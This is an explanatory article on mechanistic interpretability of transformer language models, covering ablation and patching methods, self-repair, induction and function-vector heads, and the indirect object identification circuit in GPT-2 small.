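# Head specialisation, backup heads and the Hydra effect in language model circuits

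## How researchers measure what one component does

A language model such as GPT-2 is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Training adjusts a model's millions or billions of numerical weights until its predictions are good. Nobody writes the procedure the model uses to make those predictions, so researchers have to examine its internal parts after training to learn how it works. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

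Researchers repeatedly find that single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, do jobs that a person can recognise and name. They also find that some heads and layers make the likely answer less probable, and that when they remove a part that plainly matters, later parts often make up for some of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, makes it harder to find out what a part does by removing it and seeing what goes wrong, which is one of the main ways of studying a part. The amount of self-repair, and even whether "repair" is the right word, depends a good deal on exactly what researchers remove and what they measure afterwards.

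### From a prompt to a score

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", and GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts it. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of such sentences for *Interpretability in the Wild*, and later work has used the task repeatedly.

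The model first turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer then reads from the stream and adds something back to it. A layer consists of a set of attention heads (12 in GPT-2 small) and an MLP layer, which works on one position at a time through about 3,000 neurons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have written so far, so what one component writes stays there unless a later component writes its negative.

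After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at the final token, "to", by dividing it by a number σ proportional to its overall size. (GPT-2 uses a variant called LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average first; the simpler RMSNorm skips that step.) The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This produces one raw score per token, called a logit. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities.

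Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Write cᵢ for what component i adds to the stream at the final position, and wₜ for the unembedding row of token t, with the fixed weights of the normalisation folded in. Then, up to a constant,

logit(t) = Σᵢ (wₜ · cᵢ) / σ

Each term is the direct effect of one component on token t, meaning what that component itself contributes to the score. Terms can be positive or negative, and they cancel heavily. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted individual neurons and attention channels in eighteen models and found that the contributions against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. The sum is linear only while σ is fixed. An ablation changes the stream and therefore σ, so researchers who want the sum to stay linear freeze σ at its value in the run without the ablation.

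For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure more than the alternatives they compare. Components that raise both names' logits equally don't affect it, and it changes roughly in proportion to what components add to the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. But the difference also grows when the wrong name's logit falls, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can look like an improvement.

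The logit lens applies the unembedding to the stream partway through the model, for example after layer 6, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Applying the unembedding to one component's output, with σ frozen, gives that component's direct effect. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that leads at layer 10, and that information they depend on may not appear as a leading token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the lens's readings are correlational, because they show what is present in the stream without testing whether anything uses it. The method also assumes that intermediate layers store information in the format the output layer reads, which is sometimes false. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before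 layer 21. The tuned lens, which passes the stream through a translation learned separately for each layer before applying the model's own normalisation and unembedding, did better.

### The two halves of an attention head

At each position a head does two things. It assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, and it copies a transformed version of what it finds there, in proportion to those weights. If xⱼ is the (normalised) stream at position j, the head's output at position i is

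outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV xⱼ

The weights Aᵢⱼ are the attention pattern, and for each i they add up to one. The QK matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights, scores how well position j matches position i, and a softmax turns these scores into the weights. The OV matrix, the product of the value and output weights, determines what the head writes when it reads from a given token. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. One can run the model, record all the attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In the small attention-only models they studied, ignoring normalisation, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens.

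An attention pattern alone cannot show whether a head raises or lowers the logit of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" and a head at "to" attends mostly to "Mary". If the head's OV matrix maps the vector for "Mary" to something close to the unembedding row of "Mary", the head raises that logit. A second head with the same QK matrix and an OV matrix of opposite sign would attend to the same token but lower the logit.

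Heads also affect one another. An earlier head can change a later head's query, key or value. Changing the query or key changes where the later head reads, and changing the value changes what it carries. Only what reaches the stream at the final position enters the sum for the logits described above. A head that acts at the second "John" therefore has a direct effect of exactly zero on the word after "to", and can influence that word only through later heads.

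### Taking a component out

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and their circuit for IOI contains 26 attention heads. Researchers test what a circuit does by itself by disabling every node outside it and running the rest. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) stress in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that a behaviour is always defined on a particular dataset, so an account that is accurate for one set of prompts may fail on another.

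Disabling a head is less simple than it sounds. The stream has to receive some vector from it, and the choice of vector decides what the ablation removes. A decomposition in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this plain. Split a head's output on prompt x into its average over some reference set of prompts and the deviation from that average:

c(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which removes both parts. Removing μ can cause damage unrelated to the task, because later components may depend on the average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this when zero ablation gave them noisy results.

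Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, μ, over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the output's deviation from that average, so the choice of reference set determines what information is kept. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, to preserve the grammar, such as the fact that a name belongs in a given position, but not the identity of the names. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would also have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is true of every such sentence and which the task depends on.

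Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on some other prompt, μ + δ(x′). This removes the current prompt's deviation and keeps the average, but it also adds an unrelated deviation from the other prompt. Unlike zeros, and often unlike averages, the replacement is a vector the model actually produces. The results are noisy, however. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts for each input and still saw large differences from one replacement to the next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both mean and resample ablation leave in the model whatever is constant across the reference prompts. Ablating head 9.9 on IOI templates is therefore a different operation from ablating it on random web text.

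*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists two other replacements, the constant that does the least damage to the model's loss (optimal ablation) and noise added to the input embeddings. The choice of replacement matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of the units most involved in various points of grammar. The drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher for Llama, Mistral and three other models, at 0.766 for Gemma, and at only 0.541 for GPT-2, which much circuit research relies on. This is probably because average activations are close to zero in the first five models but often far from zero in GPT-2.

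A recent criticism goes further. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that separate true statements from false ones, and placed every possible replacement value on a single scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on a prompt and a′ its activation on the matching prompt with the opposite answer. A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

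The dose is +1 when the model is undamaged, 0 when the neuron's true-or-false signal is removed, and −1 when the neuron carries the opposite signal. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 with its original signal and 3 with the opposite one. Replacing the activation with 4 removes the signal exactly, while setting it to zero gives a dose of −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. If the two activations are instead 4 and 0, zero ablation gives a dose of −1. Zero ablation can therefore remove a signal on one prompt and reverse it on another, and a researcher who reports only "zero ablation" does not know which happened. This follows from the definition of dose, whether or not the explanation of self-repair that Ahmad and colleagues base on it is correct.

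### Patching activations and paths

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, the original prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose right answer is "John". The researcher copies one head's output from the corrupted run into the original run. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" drops, the head's output carried information that depends on who gives the drink. The patch preserves whatever the two prompts share, such as the language and the need for a name at the end. A corrupted prompt with three new names would affect more heads and make it harder to tell what each one tracks.

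Copying can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric. Corrupting a component in a clean run ("noising") tests whether it is necessary, while restoring it in a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. If an output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one has no visible effect because the other still works. Backup heads resemble this second case, so noising single heads can make an important head seem unimportant.

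Patching a head changes the input of everything downstream that reads from it. Path patching narrows the change to one route. Wang and colleagues test the route from a head to a receiver, which may be a later head's query or the final residual stream, as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new one, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the head its output from the new prompt. Hold all other heads at their stored original outputs and let the MLP layers recompute.
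3. Record the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with that recorded input in the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

Researchers measure the route's importance by the change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. "Direct" has a looser meaning here than in the sum for the logits, because the route may pass through MLP layers.

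Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. Their small example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, with a separate label for each copy of the input, it computes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

There are four copies of the input, one for each path. To test whether f₁ depends on f₀, researchers feed a different input to x₃ alone, because patching the whole of f₀ would also change x₁. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that, in general, patching a component amounts to patching all its outgoing edges at once.

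### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Suppose a researcher replaces a component's output c with c̃. The change in its direct effect on token t is

ΔDE = wₜ · (c̃ − c) / σ

This is how far the logit would move if every later component, and σ, kept its value from the undamaged run. The total effect lets the later components recompute:

TE = logit(t, with c̃ in place of c) − logit(t)

McGrath and colleagues take both quantities from causal inference. They use "direct effect" for the change itself, so signs differ between papers.

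McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes both what the component adds to the answer and an input that later components may need. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary", and a later head uses its output to add another 0.2, removing the first head should lower the logit by 0.7. This is an expectation about how useful parts fit together, and no theorem guarantees it.

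Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the total effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token, and its replacement from an unrelated text contributes about nothing, ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit then falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Later components, or a change in σ, have restored 0.3 of the lost 0.5. The approximation should be checked in each case, because if the replacement contributed 0.1, ΔDE would be −0.4 and self-repair only 0.2.

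If the same ablation instead lowers the logit by 0.7, the formula gives −0.7 − (−0.5) = −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components do worse without the head. But when the head's direct effect is negative, a negative value means that later components have offset some of the ablation's effect. For example, removing a head that contributes −0.5 should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, the formula gives −0.3.

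This figure is a net value, so 0.3 could also mean 0.4 of repair and 0.1 of breakage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, therefore split the repair on IOI into three parts: weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the answer's logit, the net response of all other components, and the change in normalisation. The total varies widely between models. When they removed heads worth 0.5 logits from Pythia-410M, the rest of the model restored about 0.55. In Pythia-12B, it restored about 0.12 of the same 0.5, leaving a loss of about 0.38.

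A specialised head does one identifiable job across many prompts, such as reading from the previous token. A backup head contributes more to a task once the heads that normally do it are removed. The Hydra effect, named by McGrath and colleagues, is self-repair in which a later attention layer adds more to the answer after researchers ablate an earlier one.

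## Previous-token heads and induction heads

The most widely reported specialised heads work in pairs to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they raise the score of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. The first of the pair is a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The second is an induction head, a term that Elhage and colleagues introduced. When the text has the form [A][B] ... [A], the pair makes the model more likely to predict B next, whatever A and B are.

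### How the first head's output enters the second head's keys

If each word of the example is one token, the previous-token head at "sat" attends to "cat" and adds a transformed copy of the information there to the residual stream at "sat". That vector now encodes the identity of "sat" and, in other directions, the fact that the previous token was "cat". The head does this at every position, whether or not later components use the information.

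An induction head in a later layer uses the mark when the model reaches the second "cat". A head attends most strongly where the query from the current position matches the key from an earlier one. The induction head's query at the second "cat" encodes "cat". Its key weights respond mostly to the mark rather than to the token at each position, so its key at "sat" also encodes "cat". This matches the query, so the head attends to "sat". Its OV matrix then uses the identity of "sat" to raise that token's logit.

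In symbols, let xⱼ be the stream at position j before the previous-token head writes to it, and let P be that head's OV matrix. After the write, the stream is roughly xⱼ + P xⱼ₋₁. Leaving normalisation aside, the induction head at position i gives position j the score

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK (xⱼ + P xⱼ₋₁)

The term xᵢᵀ (W_QK P) xⱼ₋₁ compares the current token with the token before position j, and the circuit works if this term is large when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this key composition (K-composition), because one head's output becomes part of another head's keys. Without it, a head's score depends only on the tokens at i and j, and "sat" alone does not indicate that "cat" came before it. Induction heads therefore need at least two attention layers.

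Because the previous-token head writes at "sat" and not at the final position, a researcher who ranked heads by direct effect would miss it.

Many models have more complicated versions. Some induction heads match several preceding tokens rather than one, and GPT-2 also has a variant that works with pointers to positions, which the next section describes. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that strict copying is a limiting case that requires very sharp attention. With softer attention, the same circuit can give weight to partial matches, much as older language models smoothed their counts of short word sequences. Masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides, need a further change. In the small models studied in *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), one first-layer head reads the previous token and another reads the next one, and ablating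 either head shifts the prediction towards the answer the other supports.

### Two tests on random tokens

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Random tokens rule out the possibility, present in ordinary text, that a head attends to "sat" simply because "sat" often follows "cat" in English.

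The prefix-matching test uses 25 random tokens, repeated four times. At each token, it measures how much attention the head pays to the tokens that came right after earlier copies of that token. In the sequence "p q r s p q r s", for example, it measures attention from the second "q" to the first "r". The copying test measures the head's direct effect on every logit, then calculates what share of the total increase goes to the token the head attends to. Olsson and colleagues rescale this share to run from −1 to 1.

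Prefix matching measures only where a head attends. A head can pass this test and still lower the logit of the token it attends to, and Olsson and colleagues saw a few of these anti-induction heads in their larger models (a later section covers them). Copying alone is too common to identify an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads by a related measure, even though one-layer models cannot form induction heads. The copying test can also miss a head whose output later layers process further. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model attended to matching words across English, French and German, and scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

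A head that passes both tests can carry out induction on random text. The tests don't show which earlier head supplies the previous-token information, or how much the model relies on the induction head on ordinary prose. Answering those questions requires ablations or an analysis of the weights.

In practice, researchers often run only the first test, prefix matching. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it as a stand-in while accepting that the definition has two parts. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a score based on prefix matching alone was worse at finding the training examples that promote induction than one that also accounted for what the head writes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both tests to all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and seven passed both.

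The number of induction heads found in a model depends on the cut-off. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head whose average attention to the correct token exceeds 0.3, and finds 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with an extra component for copying develop only four, which suggests that ordinary models spread the same work over many heads.

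### The original evidence

Elhage and colleagues studied models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. In their two-layer model, a single first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and its output fed into the keys of several second-layer heads. Those second-layer heads attended to the predicted positions even on random tokens.

The researchers also checked the weights. A matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to map tokens back towards themselves, which both matching and copying require. The induction heads scored near the top for both. A bug had distorted the diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected version still shows the link with the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on a head that reads the last several tokens.

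In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how well the simple description of these heads fits. Scherlis replaced the heads' attention patterns in similar two-layer models with idealised ones, and measured how much of the damage from a full ablation this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches (and otherwise to the first token) avoided about 65%, and adding two-token matches avoided another 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the head's usefulness unexplained.

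Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text without changing its weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and tracked this difference during the training of 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters.

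The measure jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4 nats, the correct token at position 500 is, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as probable as the one at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. None of these changes occurred in standard one-layer models. During the jump, models became better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter* but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". Induction would be expected to cause this mistake, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

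Two things that happen at the same time need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key one position earlier:

k′ⱼ = α kⱼ + (1 − α) kⱼ₋₁

where training sets α between 0 and 1 for each head. This supplies directly what a previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models with the change now showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

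Their most direct evidence came from ablating heads one at a time in models of one to six layers. They set each head's output to zero while holding all attention patterns at their original values. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning, by their measure, came from induction heads. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the method misses what a previous-token head contributes to an induction head's keys. It also prevents later heads from changing where they attend in response, which is one way a model might repair itself (a later section discusses whether models repair the loss of induction heads).

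This evidence is strongest for attention-only models because their logits are close to a simple sum of the heads' contributions. In models with MLP layers, ablations are harder to interpret because removing a head can disturb neurons that did not use its output in a meaningful way. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues ran no head ablations, which would have taken a lot of compute, and had only 14 or 15 snapshots from training. They acknowledged that this left open the possibility that models may learn to combine layers in many ways at about this time, and that induction heads are just the easiest result to see.

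*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) offers some evidence against that alternative from a much smaller model, a two-layer one reduced to 19 effective parameters. Three of these parameters grew together to form an induction head as the loss fell, and removing the other 16 did not slow the process. But a model this simple has few other mechanisms to learn, so the result doesn't show what happens in a large one.

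Researchers have since run ablations in larger models, with mixed strength:

- *Synthetic sequences.* In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse. Removing as many other heads had little effect.
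- *Altered arithmetic.* *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) concerns prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3". Gemma-2 9B can pick up the rule, but ablating previous-token heads almost completely restored its ordinary arithmetic.
- *Random repetition.* For *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), researchers removed eight or nine previous-token heads, and accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. It started at only 4.05% and 1.00%, so this adds little.

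In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), ablating the top induction head in Pythia-70M lowered a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP layer beside it as a control lowered the score by 2.16. Induction heads can be necessary for copying without contributing the most to it.

### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

In-context learning usually means few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives some worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model has to answer a new case. Olsson and colleagues measured something different. Induction heads seemed a natural explanation for few-shot learning too, but function-vector heads are a competing explanation. These heads carry a compact representation of the task, and adding their outputs to another run can make the model perform the task even when that run's prompt has no useful examples.

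To find function-vector heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The head's function-vector score is how much this replacement raises the probability of the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related, as a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

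When Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads, as earlier researchers had found. But when they spared the induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, the damage in models with more than a billion parameters was about the same as from random ablation. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy badly, and the gap between the effects of the two ablations grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

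The result was different on the 2022 measure, the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with scale. So Olsson and colleagues may have been largely right about the quantity they measured in small models. Yin and Steinhardt's results undermine the inference from that quantity to few-shot learning in large models. Their null result for induction heads is less secure than their positive result for function-vector heads, because removing heads can also look harmless when other heads compensate.

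The two kinds of head may still be related in how they develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, and Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector to induction behaviour. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism. Another possibility is that these heads do both jobs, but removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour does more harm than that would predict. Few-shot accuracy also began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, which is hard to attribute to function-vector heads because they appeared much later.

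If induction is a stepping stone, a model that learns less copying might struggle with abstract tasks. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested something close to this by masking selected positions during training to discourage copying. Accuracy on repeated random tokens fell by 66% in one version and 89% in another. More abstract in-context learning still emerged, without the usual sudden change in loss. Some copying remained, so weak induction could still be a stepping stone, but strong induction seems unnecessary.

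Training methods also affect how much a model relies on induction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 3-billion-parameter model with one grown by duplicating layers during training and one that ran the same layers repeatedly. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, though function-vector heads remained important. Function-vector heads may themselves be of more than one kind. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides those in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers".

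### Heads that copy whole words

An induction head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation, where a word may have three tokens in one language and two in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that copy a whole word or name.

Their test uses words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w". In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replace the first half, so "waxwing" never appears in full. The researchers copy one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, at the position just before the final "w", and check whether "ax" becomes more probable. A head that makes "ax" more probable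 carries information about a token two steps ahead. To find ordinary token induction heads, they use random tokens throughout and measure the probability of the next token instead.

The two rankings had little overlap. Token induction heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept induction heads tended to attend to the last token of the word, where earlier research suggests models gather the word's meaning. However, some heads in Llama-2-7b did both.

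Concept heads seem to carry information that is largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b while it translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the output language but not the word being translated. One head can play both roles, since the highest-scoring concept head was also the highest-scoring function-vector head in both Llama models. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) sums the OV matrices of concept heads to extract a word's meaning from the residual stream, and those of token induction heads to extract its written form.

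Ablating its top concept heads made Llama-2-7b worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. With its top token heads ablated instead, it could not copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear, and the separation between the two groups of heads was weaker for single-token words.

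Copying a list of ordinary English words survived either ablation, because one route is enough when the other is missing.

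## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction heads usually help a model repeat the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for the IOI task, these heads instead act as pointers, one of the steps that lead to GPT-2 small predicting one of two names.

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with first names, places and objects, each one token long. Every template comes in two orders. In the prompt that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a drink to", the right answer, "Mary", comes before the repeated name, "John". This order is called ABBA. Swapping the first two names gives the BABA order without changing the answer. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts, but gives it an average probability of only 49%.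 The task as defined covers the choice between the two names and leaves out how the model decides that a name should come next.

One way to solve the task is to list the names so far, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit does roughly this. They traced the circuit backwards from the output, using path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. Information flows in the opposite direction, from the earlier heads to the logits. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero, and brackets mark heads with a blurrier attention pattern.

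| Class | Heads | Acts at | Mostly attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 (0.10) | second "John" | first "John" | marks the name as repeated |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 (5.8, 5.9) | second "John" | "went" | marks the name as repeated |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | turns name movers away from the first "John" |
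| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | copies names when the name movers are missing |

These add up to the 26 heads in the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper. The total is 28 in their ICLR 2023 abstract and in the abstract on their NeurIPS listing. Later sections cover the negative and backup name movers.

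### Marking the repeated name

The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 act at the second "John" and attend to the first. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on random tokens, both were among the three heads that attended most strongly to an earlier copy of the current token.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 use the usual induction mechanism to attend from the second "John" to "went". Their useful output here is information about where the first "John" was, which later heads read from the residual stream at the second "John".

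To find the heads that matter at this stage, Wang and colleagues patched the path from each head at the second "John" to the values of the S-inhibition heads. Four heads made a clear difference: the two duplicate-token heads and the two induction heads. The three heads in brackets act through the S-inhibition heads' keys instead, and Wang and colleagues suspect they amplify the same signal.

The evidence for the duplicate-token and induction heads is weaker than for the later heads. Wang and colleagues did not check the weights to see whether duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens and copy their positions. They also did not work out how an induction head's output serves as a pointer.

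### Turning attention away from it

The four S-inhibition heads act at the final token, "to", where they give the second "John" an average attention of 0.51. The information they copy from it enters the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched this route for all four heads together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Removing the four heads from the circuit leaves a logit difference of only 0.24, so almost all of the circuit's preference for "Mary" depends on them.

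There are two ways a query could steer a name mover away from the first "John". It could carry the identity of the name to avoid, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal, or the place to avoid, which they call the position signal. They separated the two by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and patching them into a run on the original one. Suppose the altered sentence swaps the first two names. "John" is still the repeated name, but its first occurrence now sits where "Mary" sits in the original, so the patched outputs carry the right token signal and the wrong position signal. If the altered sentence instead has two new names in the original pattern, the position signal is right and the token signal has nothing to do with either original name. Combining such changes gives six cases, with these logit differences:

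| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random token signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let p be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and let t be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. Then

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

fits the six values with an average error of 7% of the unpatched logit difference. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. Inverting the position signal makes the model prefer "John" even when the token signal is intact, whereas inverting the token signal alone only halves the preference for "Mary".

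The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with the names in other positions did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while using sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much. The token signal must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, presumably directly from the token "John" that they attend to.

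### What the position signal encodes

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to mostly encode the distance between the two copies of "John", because absolute position seemed not to matter. When they took the S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which shifts both copies by the same amount, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 against 3.56).

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They applied it to the output of attention layer 5 and removed the directions one at a time. Three of the directions noticeably affected the logit difference when removed. All three were active on repeated names, and which ones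 were active depended on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and".

They then tested the idea without the autoencoder by patching in the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second copy of the name, taken from other sentences. These sentences had new names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two copies, and kept only the order around "and" the same. Patching preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. Outputs from a sentence that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and" preserved 43%.

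The 93% is strong evidence that distance is not the main signal in these two layers, since the extra text changed the distance and had little effect. The 43% is harder to interpret, because much of the signal depends on "and" but a good part remains without it. The test does not cover the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3.

The order of the names around "and" also distinguishes ABBA prompts from BABA prompts, and GPT-2 small seems to handle the two differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For every important head, they looked for the earlier components, and the directions in those components' outputs, that made it attend where it did. The circuits fell into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear subdivision by wording. The groups shared many signals,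 but name mover 9.9 received very different ones in each.

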